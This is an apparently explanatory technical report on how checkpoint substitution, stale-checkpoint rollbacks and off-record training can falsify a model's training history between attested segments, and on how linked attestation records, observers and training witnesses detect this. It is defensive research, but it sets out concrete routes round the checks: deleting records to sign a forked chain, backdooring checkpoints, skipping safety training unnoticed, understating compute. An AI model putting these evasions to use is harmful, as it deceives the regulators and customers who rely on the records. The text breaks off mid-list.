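# Off-record training and checkpoint substitution between the attested segments of a training run

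## Why a training run has breaks and what an attestation claims

Checkpoint substitution and off-record training are two ways of falsifying the history of a machine-learning model. Both are possible because the training run of a large model stops and restarts many times over weeks or months. The run is a long series of steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of data, and an algorithm called the optimizer corrects the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. At each restart, the machines load a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state, from storage. Checkpoint substitution means swapping that copy for another, while off-record training means training the copy further without any record of it and then putting it back.

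Breaks in a training run matter when somebody relies on a record of the training. A customer may want evidence that a model never saw stolen data, and a regulator may want to know how much computing power the training used. A developer can supply such evidence by having a component on the training machines measure what each stretch of training, or segment, loads and saves, and sign the result. The signed record covers only the segment, not the break that follows, when the saved state is in storage and nobody attests any training.

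### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint holds what the machines need to resume training from where they stopped. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists what the Chinese company ByteDance saves. The weights and the optimizer's working data come from the memory of the GPUs, the processors that do the training arithmetic. The host machines' ordinary memory supplies the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator, the step number and the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large a correction each step makes.

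The weights are the smaller part. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026), in *DataStates-LLM*, give 13 GB of weights against 82 GB of optimizer state, and they state that a successful restart cannot do without the latter. They do not test the point, but the arithmetic of Adam, a widely used optimizer, bears it out. For each weight $w$, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ (the slope of the error with respect to that weight) and a running average $v$ of its square. Step $t$ then performs

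$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are constants, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction that depends on the step number. Suppose $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the saved average is $m = 0.02$ and the next gradient is $g = -0.05$. The new average is $0.018 - 0.005 = 0.013$, which is positive, so the weight goes down. Now load the same weight with the average reset to zero. The new average is $-0.005$, and the weight goes up. The weights were identical, the next batch was identical, and the first step after the restart still went the other way.

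The gradient in turn depends on which batch comes next, and in many models on random numbers too. An attacker can therefore change what the model learns without editing any weights, for instance by moving the data position forward so that the run skips a block of examples. This may only require editing a tiny file. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that writes the full state to storage every 100 steps but writes the data position to a small separate file at every step. The system depends on that file to enforce its rule that the run must train on each batch exactly once.

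Even a complete checkpoint does not fully determine the rest of a run, because GPU operations can give slightly different results when repeated. Salpekar and colleagues got equivalent checkpoints from repeated runs on a single machine by switching off some speed optimizations and forcing deterministic algorithms. The saved random state also helps make runs repeatable. *Goku* (2025), a report on video-generation models, gives tracing malicious attacks as one reason for wanting reproducible restarts.

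### Why runs stop and restart

Most large training jobs are synchronous, meaning all GPUs must finish a step before any can start the next, so one failed GPU stops thousands of others. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating faults in such jobs, sorts failures by how they are fixed. Restarting the processes clears many software faults, while operators have to replace, repair or exclude faulty hardware. In either case, the job goes back to its last checkpoint.

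*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's pre-training job stopped 466 times over 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or about once every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for firmware upgrades or changes to configuration and data. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Staff had to intervene substantially only three times. Automation handled the rest, so most of the time probably nobody was looking at which checkpoint the job resumed from.

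Newer figures show that interruptions are still a problem. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a cluster of 504 GPUs in late 2025 and finds 23 abnormal terminations in 1,294 hours of training, or one every 56.2 hours. For most of the period the cluster saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours, and a crash lost 0.98 hours of work on average. For much larger jobs, Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs, and one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. The 18-minute figure should be treated with some caution, because the paper presents it as an estimate in the introduction and as production data later, and simple scaling from the 32,000-GPU job (assuming eight GPUs to a server) would give one failure about every 50 minutes.

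At that rate, restarting the whole job each time is very wasteful. Meta divides the job into replicas, so that healthy replicas keep training while a failed one restarts and copies its state from a neighbour's memory over the network. State copied this way never passes through checkpoint storage. But according to the same paper, most large systems still stop the whole job and reload a checkpoint.

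People also stop runs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports 9,582 manual restarts for code or data changes in three months, 17.3% of all incidents on the company's platform. One chart shows a 1,000-GPU job that went through 28 runs in ten days. After changing the code, engineers sometimes go back several steps to confirm that the new code reproduces the old loss curve bit for bit. Loss spikes are another common reason for going back.

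Competition for machines also causes breaks. A scheduler may pre-empt a job, taking its machines away for other work, or make it wait. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training on a cluster that opened to other users partway through, after which every restarted job had to queue until enough machines were free. A job may also resume on fewer or more GPUs, and its checkpoint then needs resharding, which means regrouping the same numbers to suit the new GPU count. *ByteCheckpoint*, by Wan and colleagues, reports 1,870 cases of this at pre-training restarts in six months.

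Resharding complicates any check on checkpoint files. ByteDance used to run a separate job that downloaded the checkpoint, rewrote it and uploaded the new version, which took about half an hour on average. An authorised program therefore changed the files during a break for an innocent reason. A check that compares the bytes before and after the break would raise a false alarm unless somebody also recorded the conversion. ByteDance's newer method reshards the checkpoint while loading it and leaves the stored files unchanged.

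Breaks can be long. On the cluster that Lablup studied, loading the checkpoint and training data took a median of 31 minutes. Median total downtime was 1.9 hours in the four cases where an automatic retry succeeded and 3.3 hours in the 17 cases where people restarted the job. Downtime reached a maximum of 53 hours, since some failures happened at night or on a weekend. Breaks also happen after pre-training. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the developer trains the model on rewards, can also last weeks or months, with machine failures along the way.

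### An example run

The same invented run illustrates every attack. The developer plans 40,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 1,000. The job crashes at steps 10,400, 23,700 and 31,200, and each time it reloads the latest checkpoint.

| Segment | Starts from | Ends at checkpoint | Crash at step | Steps lost | Steps computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | initial weights | 10,000 | 10,400 | 400 | 10,400 |
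| 2 | checkpoint 10,000 | 23,000 | 23,700 | 700 | 13,700 |
| 3 | checkpoint 23,000 | 31,000 | 31,200 | 200 | 8,200 |
| 4 | checkpoint 31,000 | 40,000 | none | 0 | 9,000 |
| Total | | | | 1,300 | 41,300 |

The first crash wipes the machines' memory, so the 400 steps after checkpoint 10,000 are lost and the second segment computes them again. The first segment therefore ends at step 10,000, even though the machines had reached step 10,400. Nobody could have known that checkpoint 10,000 would end a segment when it was being saved.

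The run thus has two correct step counts. The final model is the product of 40,000 steps, but the machines computed 41,300 because they ran 1,300 steps twice. The cluster's electricity use should reflect the larger count, which is 3.25% above the plan.

Three crashes are few compared with real training runs. Salpekar and colleagues give an average of 20 seconds per step for their very large jobs. At that speed, 40,000 steps take a little over nine days. In that time, a run would crash about four times at Lablup's failure rate and stop about 80 times at the Llama 3 rate.

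### Digests, signatures and attestations

The basic tool for recording a checkpoint is the digest, a short string that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the digest, and if the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. A digital signature ties a digest to a key. The signer produces the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attestation is a signed statement about a file or a process.

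Guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, sets out what such statements can claim. In CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". Applied to the example run, the claims are these:

- Integrity: checkpoint 23,000 has this digest.
- Provenance: checkpoint 23,000 came out of this training code, run on this data, starting from checkpoint 10,000.
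- Property: the final model reached this score on that test.

A segment record is a provenance claim produced by the attester, the component that measures what a training job loads and saves and signs the result. In *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a research framework from Intel, the training provider installs an attestation client in its own system and supports it with a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from other software. The verifier is the person or body that checks the records. In Atlas, the verifier may be a user of the model, a vendor or a regulator, who decides beforehand what the records should show and compares them against that.

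In CoSAI's procedure, the verifier first decides which identities to trust, then validates the signature, recomputes the digests from the files on disk and compares them with the signed ones. CoSAI recommends doing this as late as possible, ideally just before the model is loaded from disk into memory, because a change made between the check and the load would go undetected. When loading takes half an hour, there is more time for such a change, and the safest course is to hash the bytes as they enter memory.

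A large checkpoint is also split across many files. The 7-billion-parameter example in *DataStates-LLM* has 156. If the attester signs each file separately, an attacker can mix files from different checkpoints and every signature will still be valid. Training can resume from a mixed checkpoint. *LLMTailor* (2026) presents a tool that combines layers and their optimizer states from several earlier checkpoints into one that can be used to resume training. The tool needs some preparation before training starts, but it shows that a checkpoint can load without error even if the run was never in that state. CoSAI advises signing a single manifest that lists the digests of all the files, so that the signature covers the whole set.

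A valid signature on a checkpoint proves that whoever holds the key signed exactly these bytes, but not that they are the right bytes to resume from. That depends on the history of the run, which a signed digest of one checkpoint does not contain. When the example run crashes at step 23,700, storage contains 23 checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 23,000, all with valid signatures. A job that checks only the signature will accept any of them, as well as checkpoints from other runs if the attester signs those with the same key. Each file contains its own step number, but that helps only someone who already knows that the latest checkpoint is 23,000 and that it belongs to this run.

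A valid signature does not make a claim true. CoSAI expects consumers to stop trusting the author of a false claim, but someone must first discover that the claim is false. CoSAI also warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, and advises signing at both points. Every break during a training run creates a similar opportunity for tampering.

### Three attackers

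What an attack can achieve depends on what the attacker controls.

The outsider has only write access to checkpoint storage, perhaps through stolen credentials. They can overwrite, delete or restore files during a break, but they have no signing key and cannot change the training job. Their most likely goal is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Spoczynski and colleagues include external adversaries of this kind in their threat model, who get in through vulnerable components of a training service or a model repository. If somebody checks signatures, any new data from the outsider will fail, so the outsider can only use files that already carry a valid signature.

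The insider, who may be a contractor, operates the training job but not the attester. The insider chooses the code, the data and the checkpoint to load, and can start other jobs on the same cluster, which the attester will also measure and sign. The insider may want a backdoor too, or may want to save money or train on data that must not appear in the record, such as private or pirated text. Atlas lists service providers who shorten or omit critical steps to cut their costs. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, is an expensive step that a buyer might not immediately notice was missing. The insider can also create a break at any time by killing the job, and one more stop among hundreds of ordinary ones will hardly stand out.

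A developer who also controls the attester can sign anything. Atlas considers dishonest producers who misdeclare what went into a model or want to evade regulation. But it treats the transparency service that generates and stores the evidence as trusted, and expects model vendors to be among those running such services, so it does not protect against a dishonest vendor who runs one. Besides hiding data or skipped safety training, a developer who controls the attester may want to understate the total compute, for example where a rule imposes duties based on the compute used to train a model. Without tampering with any files, the developer could train the example run for another 20,000 steps, leave them out of the records and sign a history of 40,000 steps, and every signature would be valid. To catch this, a verifier needs evidence that the developer did not produce, or must repeat part of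 the training and compare the results.

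## Linked segment records and a single statement for the whole run

Suppose the attester signs only what it has measured, and nobody else can use its key. A developer can then document a training run in two ways. The attester can sign a record of every segment, with each record referring to the one before it, or somebody can sign a single statement about the whole run once the final model exists. The linked records take more work to produce and check, but they let the verifier compare records at every break between segments.

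### What each record contains

The table shows both designs for the example run, with segment 2 as the sample segment.

| Field | Record of segment 2 | Run-level statement |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | same value as in the other three records | none |
| Index | 2 | none |
| Starting state | digest of checkpoint 10,000 | digest of the initial weights |
| End state | digest of checkpoint 23,000 | digest of the final model |
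| Step range | 10,001 to 23,000 | none |
| Code | digest | digest |
| Configuration | digest | none |
| Data | digest | digest |
| Previous record | digest of record 1 | none |
| Signature | over all the fields above | over all the fields above |

The attester draws the run identifier at random before training starts and copies it into every record. The data digest covers a list of the training files and the order in which the run reads them, so the verifier can work out from a segment's step range which batches it used. None of the four records covers the 1,300 steps lost in the crashes, so the step ranges add up to 40,000.

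The code and configuration digests can change during the run because engineers sometimes stop it to change the code. A verifier should therefore check these digests against a list of approved versions rather than require them to match across all four records.

The input digest identifies the file that the job loaded, and the previous record's digest identifies a signed statement. Because record 4 contains the digest of record 3, which contains the digest of record 2, and so on, a verifier who knows the digest of record 4 will notice a change to any field in any of the four records. But an attester could have the right previous record while the job loads the wrong checkpoint, and only the input digest would reveal this.

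### Two ways to sign for a whole run

The fields of a run-level statement can stand for two quite different claims, depending on what the signer did before signing.

The simplest approach is to sign after training ends. When the example run reaches step 40,000, a release engineer computes and signs the digests of the initial weights, the data, the code and the final model. The engineer has measured only these files, and believes, or has read in the training logs, that this code and data turned the initial weights into the final model. If the job had loaded a tampered checkpoint after the second crash, the final model would have a different digest, and the engineer would have signed that digest instead.

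A stronger approach is to run an observer outside the training job, so that it keeps running through every crash and restart. The observer records the digest of each checkpoint the job saves. When the job restarts after a crash, the observer compares the recorded digest with that of the checkpoint the job loads, and it does not sign the final statement if they differ. In the example run, it makes three comparisons, at checkpoints 10,000, 23,000 and 31,000.

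The verifier cannot repeat these comparisons, because the statement does not include the intermediate digests. The statement's fields also do not show whether an observer was present, so the verifier has to know who signed and what that signer does before signing. An observer that runs for weeks will probably restart and reload its saved state from storage. Anyone who can replace that state with an older copy can make the observer accept an older checkpoint. This is still an improvement, since a few bytes of state are easier to protect than a checkpoint of many gigabytes.

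### The verifier's seven checks

With a chain of segment records, the verifier does the comparing. Before the run, the developer declares the run identifier and the digest of the initial weights. Afterwards, the verifier makes seven checks in this order:

1. Signature: the attester's key has signed every record.
2. Run identifier: every record contains the declared identifier.
3. Consecutive index: the indices run 1, 2, 3, 4 with no gaps or repeats, and each step range begins where the previous one ended.
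4. State link: each record's input digest equals the previous record's output digest.
5. Record link: each record contains the digest of the previous record.
6. Both ends: the first input digest matches the declared start, and the last output digest matches the released model.
7. Chain head: the last record presented is the latest one that the attester signed for this run.

For the honest example run, the verifier checks four signatures, four identifiers and four indices, then one state link and one record link at each of the three breaks. It also makes two comparisons for the ends of the run and one for the chain head. All of these checks succeed.

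Suppose an outsider changes a single number in checkpoint 23,000 during the second break, and the job loads the altered file without checking it. The attester correctly records the digest of the altered file. Record 3 has a valid signature, the right identifier and index, and the right digest for record 2. But its input digest differs from the output digest in record 2, so the state link fails. The verifier learns that the change happened after the save at step 23,000 and before segment 3 began.

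The verifier can perform every check from the records alone except confirming the chain head. If the developer drops record 4 and releases checkpoint 31,000 as the final model, the remaining three records still form a valid chain. The verifier must therefore either receive the records during the run or get the latest record from another source, such as a public log.

At the end of the chain, the released model usually has a different digest from checkpoint 40,000, even in an honest run, because the checkpoint contains the optimizer state as well as the weights. If the attester signs a manifest that lists each file separately, the verifier can compare just the weight files. If the developer converts the weights to another format for release, somebody has to attest the conversion too.

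With a run-level statement, the verifier can check the signature and both ends. It has no fields for the other five checks.

### Signing before a crash

Ideally, the attester would sign a segment's record when the segment ends, but a crash can prevent this. When the first segment crashes at step 10,400, the training process stops, and an attester on the same machine may stop with it. The attester also could not have marked checkpoint 10,000 in advance as the end of the segment, because the crash came without warning.

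The attester must therefore sign a record every time a checkpoint becomes durable, meaning that storage has confirmed all its files. In the first segment, it signs ten records with index 1 and the same input digest, but with step ranges that grow from 1–1,000 to 1–10,000. After the crash, the verifier uses the last of these records, and record 2 contains its digest, which confirms the choice. Over the whole run, the attester signs 40 records and the verifier uses four. The attester could instead give each 1,000 steps its own index. This would avoid having several valid records with the same index, but the verifier would have to check a chain of 40 records.

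Many jobs write checkpoints in the background while training continues, so the timing of the signature matters. If the attester signs as soon as the write begins and the machine crashes before the write finishes, the chain contains a checkpoint that nobody can load. An honest job then has to resume from the previous checkpoint, and the state link fails without any attack. If the attester signs late, a crash may leave a complete checkpoint without a record, and a job that refuses to load it loses another 1,000 steps. A safe order is to compute the digest from memory, wait until storage confirms the files, sign the record, send the record to another machine, and only then let the job treat the checkpoint as a possible resume point. Computing the digest from memory also prevents an attacker from changing the file before the attester has read it.

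### Formats from software supply chains

Software developers have a similar problem, because somebody can swap a file between the steps of writing, compiling and packaging a program. in-toto is an open-source framework that records these steps. According to DevGuard's *The In-Toto Framework*, whoever performs a step creates a link file with the command that was run and the hashes of the files used (the materials) and created (the products). A separate document, the layout, lists the expected steps and the rules for their files.

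In a layout for the example run, segment 2 could have the rule `MATCH checkpoint-10000/* WITH PRODUCTS FROM segment-1`. It approves the checkpoint files that segment 2 loaded if they have the same hashes as the files that segment 1 saved. This check is the state link. But in-toto allows any file that no rule forbids, so the developer has to add `DISALLOW *` at the end, or a checkpoint with the wrong hash will also pass.

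A link file contains no digest of the previous link file, so in-toto has a state link but no record link. Unplanned segments are also a problem, because each rule names the step whose products it refers to, and the developer cannot list four segments before the run without knowing how often it will crash. A layout written afterwards would describe what happened rather than what the developer had planned. Crashes also interfere with the recording command, which records the materials in one call at the start of a step, then records the products and writes the link file in a second call at the end, which a crashed segment never reaches.

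SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework with increasingly strict security levels, has a provenance format that resembles the run-level statement. Each document describes one build of a program and lists the parameters, the files the build used and the digest of the output. It may also include an identifier for the build and its start and finish times. SLSA recommends the format but does not require it.

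If the developer treats the whole training run as one build, the provenance will probably omit the checkpoints, because SLSA advises against listing all intermediate files. Treating each segment as a build works better, since segment 2 would then list checkpoint 10,000 as an input and checkpoint 23,000 as its output. Whether the input is reliably listed still depends on how the job found it. If an engineer passes the checkpoint's location as a parameter, the provenance has to include that location, since SLSA requires a complete list of external parameters at Build Level 3. If the job searches storage for the latest checkpoint, as an automatic restart might, the checkpoint is only a dependency, and SLSA requires only a best effort to list dependencies.

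The same format helps clarify what a signature stands for. Each document names a builder, meaning the platform and everyone the verifier must trust to run the build faithfully and record it correctly. The builder's identifier should lead to documentation of how accurate and complete the provenance is. For a training run, that documentation could state whether the signer watched every restart or only hashed the files at the end.

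Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a much fuller run-level statement for language models in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. It covers datasets and how the run sampled them, training scripts, software versions, hyperparameters, hashed random seeds, the type of accelerator, start and end times, a checksum of the training logs, and digests of the outputs. They would sign these claims through Sigstore, a software signing service, and have an automatic gate allow, quarantine or block the model depending on the evidence. But the statement doesn't list the checkpoints the run loaded along the way. The checksum of the logs would reflect a restart, but an insider who controls the training job also controls what it logs. The proposal is a position paper with a planned evaluation but no measurements yet.

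Sun and Evans (2026), two engineers at Dell, describe combining several existing tools, including SLSA and signed evidence about the training environment, in the abstract of a conference talk. They report that they could detect stages that were unverified or out of order. This resembles the index check, applied to a whole development pipeline. The abstract gives no figures and does not mention restarts.

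### Linking one attestation to the next

Atlas, a research framework from Intel, links records by hash. According to Spoczynski and colleagues, the attestation client ends each operation by signing the hashes of all inputs and outputs with a key generated inside the trusted execution environment. It also includes the hash of each verified input's attestation. If each segment counts as one operation, record 3 contains the hash of record 2, because record 2 is the attestation for checkpoint 23,000, which segment 3 takes as input.

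The link thus depends on which file the job loaded, not on the order of events. If the job had loaded another attested checkpoint, the client would have included that checkpoint's attestation instead, and the link would look equally correct. To find out whether record 2 was the latest, the verifier can check the log, to which the client sends all its attestations. New entries can be added to this log, but nobody can remove or change old ones without detection. The verifier can find the chain head by searching the log for later records, but not by only confirming that the presented ones are there.

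Spoczynski and colleagues let verifiers decide how far back to trace a model's history, and their prototype can save time by starting from a trusted intermediate point. The verifier then relies on an earlier check of everything before that point, including the start of the run. The client signs at the end of an operation, so covering a segment that crashes would require the more frequent signing described above. In preliminary tests on fine-tuning small models, the prototype slowed training by less than 8%. Training across several machines remains future work.

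In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), the trainer produces a zero-knowledge proof for every training step instead of relying on an attester for the training arithmetic. Such a proof shows that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the data. Each proof links the model's digest before the step, $h_t$, to its digest after the step, $h_{t+1}$. The trainer also commits to Adam's running averages and links them from step to step. The step proofs fold into one proof per epoch (a pass through the data), and the epoch proofs fold into a single proof that leads from $h_0$ to the final digest $h_T$.

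The result is a single statement about the whole run that specifies its start, end, dataset and rules. It also links each step's starting state to the previous step's final state. After a crash, the trainer can load any file, but the next step's proof can be combined with the others only if it starts from the previous step's final digest.

The paper is not consistent about what that digest is, though. In most places $h_t$ is a hash of the weights, but one formula gives

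$$h_{t+1} = H(h_t \,\|\, H(\Delta_t) \,\|\, \eta_t \,\|\, \text{meta}_t)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ joins values together, $\Delta_t$ is the update, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $\text{meta}_t$ identifies the batch and step. A job that resumes from a checkpoint can recompute a hash of the weights from the file. It cannot recompute the chained version that way, so the trainer would have to save the digest along with the checkpoint.

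Checking the final proof takes less than 0.2 seconds, but producing the step proofs is slow. Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. At that rate, a single prover would need 8 to 14 days for 40,000 steps, although several provers can work in parallel. Proving a pre-training step, which changes every weight, would take far more computation.

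### A record for every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, also check every training step, but with a small fraction of this overhead. They want researchers to be able to trust claims about a model's training data without repeating the training. They assume a dishonest trainer who controls the training script, the data pipeline, and the machine's memory and storage.

The attester writes a chain of signed records called a tape. The opening record contains a random number used only for this run, a timestamp, the settings, a digest of the initial weights and optimizer state, and a digest of the update function, which is the program that performs one training step. The attester gets this function by exporting the compiled training step as a closed program. It also measures the program's size, because a large enough program could contain undeclared training data.

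Each update then proceeds as follows:

1. The attester commits to the weights, the optimizer state and the batch before the update. A commitment is a short value that ties the trainer to particular content.
2. The trainer performs the update, and the attester commits to the new weights and the new optimizer state.
3. The attester derives a random-looking number from these commitments and the tape so far. This number decides whether it will replay the update, which happens 1% of the time in the experiments.
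4. In a replay, the attester restores the old state, runs the declared update function on the recorded batch and compares the result with the commitments. It also picks one weight at random and writes both versions of it to the tape.
5. If the trainer wants to release a checkpoint, the attester adds a full hash of its weights and a sample of their values.

Because the trainer commits before the updates to be replayed are drawn, they cannot cheat only on the updates that will escape a replay. The attester also records hashes of short, overlapping stretches of text from the batches, so a verifier can later check whether a given passage was in the training data.

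Hashing all the weights twice per step would be slow, so Liu and Sharma use a sketch. The attester multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix $Q$ with far fewer columns and hashes the product. Suppose a row has three weights and $Q$ has the single column $(0.6, 0.64, 0.48)$. The sketch depends on $0.6w_1 + 0.64w_2 + 0.48w_3$, so changing any one weight alone changes the sum. An attacker can still hide a change by raising $w_1$ by 0.064 and lowering $w_2$ by 0.06, because the two effects cancel. In general, if $Q$ has $l$ columns, a hidden change must alter at least $l+1$ weights in each row it touches.

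The optimizer state gets a different hash, which covers every value and uses secret random coefficients. Over $T$ rounds, two different states produce the same result with probability at most about $2^{-T}$.

These commitments lead to what Liu and Sharma call the state-continuity lemma. If the verifier accepts the tape, then for every pair of neighbouring updates $u_i$ and $u_{i+1}$,

$$\theta^{\text{post}}(u_i) = \theta^{\text{pre}}(u_{i+1}), \qquad C_\theta^{\text{post}}(u_i) = C_\theta^{\text{pre}}(u_{i+1}), \qquad C_s^{\text{post}}(u_i) = C_s^{\text{pre}}(u_{i+1})$$

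where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $C_\theta$ for their sketch and $C_s$ for the hash of the optimizer state. In other words, each update starts from exactly what the previous one produced. This is the state link, applied at every step of the run.

The verifier can check the second and third equations by comparing values on the tape. The first does not follow from them, since different weights can have the same sketch. The proof derives it from the assumption that the attester ensures the weights stay in the same memory buffer from one update to the next. That is reasonable while the process is running. After a crash, the buffer is gone and the weights are loaded from a file, so the assumption no longer applies where one segment must be linked to the next. The full checkpoint hash could tie the reloaded weights to the tape, but it leaves out the optimizer state, and the attester discards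 the secret coefficients used to compute the optimizer hash. Liu and Sharma do not try to solve this problem and treat an aborted run as a failed one. A version for long runs would have to add a full digest of the optimizer state at every checkpoint.

The records on the tape are also linked, because each contains the hash of the one before it. Each record has its own signing key and contains the public key for the next record. After signing a record, the attester derives the next key from the current one and then retires the current one. An attacker who breaks into the attester halfway through the run cannot rewrite the earlier records, because their keys have been retired and cannot be recovered from the current key. Later records lack this protection, since an attacker who also has the attester's other secrets can derive their keys.

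The verifier checks a tape by verifying the signatures, comparing neighbouring commitments, linking the first record to the declared initial state and looking for the released model among the tape's checkpoints. The released model does not have to be the last checkpoint, so the verification procedure has no chain-head check of its own. However, the software sends the records to the verifier's server during training, so the verifier can see whether more records followed.

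Liu and Sharma tested detection by replacing, adding and removing training sequences. With 1% of updates replayed, the system caught nearly every attack large enough to poison a model by the standards of earlier research. Attacks on fewer updates are more likely to escape, and 300 tampered updates would all escape a 1% replay about 5% of the time. In a model with 100 million parameters, the sketch also caught random changes to the weights almost every time. In a harder test, they used an optimizer to look for altered weights that would change the model's output on chosen malicious text, preserve its output on training text and leave the sketch the same. The sketch still flagged every attempt shown in their plots, and large changes in output on the malicious text came with damage to output on the training text.

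The proven guarantee is much weaker than these experiments suggest. If the sketch misses a change, a replay can detect it only if the one weight it checks at random is among those changed. For a change to a million weights out of 2.02 billion, the guaranteed detection rate is about 5 in a million per update. This figure applies to direct edits of the weights that leave the optimizer state correct. Training on different data would also change the running averages in the optimizer state, which the replay compares in full, so the 1% replay rate applies to data attacks with an optimizer such as Adam. The evidence that the method catches hidden edits to the weights comes mainly from the optimizer test, which used one small model and 64-token sequences.

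For a model with 2.02 billion parameters split across two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system saves time by copying the optimizer state to ordinary memory while the GPUs exchange data. It also recovers the old weights for a replay by subtracting the update from the new ones, so it doesn't keep a copy. With the same slowdown, the example run of just over nine days would take up to 1.8 days longer, but measurements on two GPUs are weak evidence for the slowdown on a cluster of thousands.

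These overheads also depend on a shortcut. In the formal version, a cryptographic system proves that the attester's program ran correctly. Liu and Sharma instead measured a version that runs the attester on the trainer's own machine as an obfuscated program, with its code scrambled to hide the keys. They assume that the trainer cannot imitate, extract or alter it. To test this, they gave the software to an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid tape for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit, and they describe the protection of the Python code around the attester as best-effort. An expert with more time and full control of the machine is a more serious threat than this agent, and anyone who extracts the keys can sign a tape for training that never happened.

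## Resuming from an older checkpoint of the same run

When the example run crashes at step 31,200, the job should reload checkpoint 31,000. Suppose the operator loads checkpoint 23,000 instead and trains from there to step 40,000 on different data. Checkpoint 23,000 is a stale checkpoint, meaning an authentic one that later checkpoints have superseded. Its signature is still valid, so the operator doesn't need to forge one. The attester's signature on the new segment is also valid, because the attester correctly measures what the job loads and saves.

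An outsider with write access to storage can cause a similar restart without access to the job. If they delete checkpoints 24,000 to 31,000 during the break, a restart script that loads the latest checkpoint will resume from 23,000. This undoes 8,000 steps of training, though the outsider cannot choose the data for the next segment.

### Two records for the same steps

Detection depends on whether the attester still has record 3, which covers steps 23,001 to 31,000. If so, it assigns index 4 to the new segment and includes the digest of record 3. The state link then fails, because record 3 ends at checkpoint 31,000 and the new segment starts from checkpoint 23,000.

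But the crash may have wiped the attester's memory along with the training process. In that case, it has to read its latest record from storage, and the operator can delete every version of record 3 first. The attester finds record 2 and signs the new segment as the third. There are now two third records, 3A and 3B:

| Field | Record 3A (deleted) | Record 3B (presented) |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 3 | 3 |
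| Starting state | digest of checkpoint 23,000 | digest of checkpoint 23,000 |
| End state | digest of checkpoint 31,000 | digest of the new checkpoint 40,000 |
| Step range | 23,001 to 31,000 | 23,001 to 40,000 |
| Data | digest of the original list | digest of a different list |
| Previous record | digest of record 2 | digest of record 2 |

The verifier receives records 1, 2 and 3B, and both links hold at every break. The chain-head check can also succeed, because 3B is the latest record the attester signed for this run. Asking for the chain head once, after training, is therefore not enough. Someone outside the operator's control must have received 3A before the crash, and must accept a new record only if it continues the one they already hold. They would reject 3B as soon as the job saved its first new checkpoint, at step 24,000.

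A public log like the one in Atlas can do this job if verifiers search it by run identifier. They would then find both 3A and 3B and see that the run forks at checkpoint 23,000.

Records 1, 2 and 3B nevertheless describe accurately how the released model was trained. The weights of checkpoint 31,000 did not go into it, so a customer can correctly learn from the records which data shaped the model. But the chain omits the discarded branch. The machines computed 49,300 steps, while the presented chain and the steps lost in the first two crashes account for only 41,100, so a regulator who counts compute would miss 8,200 steps. A customer who saw 3A earlier, perhaps because that segment contained safety training, would wrongly believe that the released model had received that training.

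Timing is weak evidence of a discarded branch. At 20 seconds per step, 8,200 steps take about 46 hours, and the operator could describe that gap as downtime. Lablup's longest break, on a much smaller cluster, was 53 hours. Electricity readings would be harder to explain as downtime, because the GPUs were working throughout.

A run-level statement signed after training does not help, because the signer does not observe which checkpoints the job loaded. A continuous observer would detect that the job did not load checkpoint 31,000 and would withhold its signature, unless an attacker had replaced the observer's own saved state with an old copy.

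### Honest rollbacks

Developers sometimes resume from an older checkpoint on purpose. Google's 2022 report on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, describes about 20 sudden jumps in the loss. Each time, the engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the loss did not jump again at that point. The same batches caused no jump when training started from a different checkpoint, so the data alone did not cause the jumps.

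An attacker would also resume from an older checkpoint and train on different data. A verifier who applies the state link strictly would reject PaLM's training run, which was rolled back after loss spikes, but an exception for loss spikes would let any attacker use one as an excuse. The developer therefore has to record each rollback.

Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, present a system for this called REBOUND. They designed it for software releases, where administrators often have to reinstall an earlier version after a faulty update. Earlier protections against stale data treat every rollback as an attack. REBOUND instead treats an authorised rollback as a new step forward, which happens to reuse old content:

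1. A reference monitor, an isolated program that handles every change, adds an entry to an append-only log. The entry states who requested the rollback, why, the current versions and the target.
2. The monitor checks the approvals and makes sure that nobody has withdrawn the target version.
3. It verifies the target against the latest signed digest of the whole system, which also covers the history.
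4. It creates a new version with the old content and a pointer to the version that the content came from.
5. It logs the completion and signs a new digest of the whole system together with the next value of a hardware counter.

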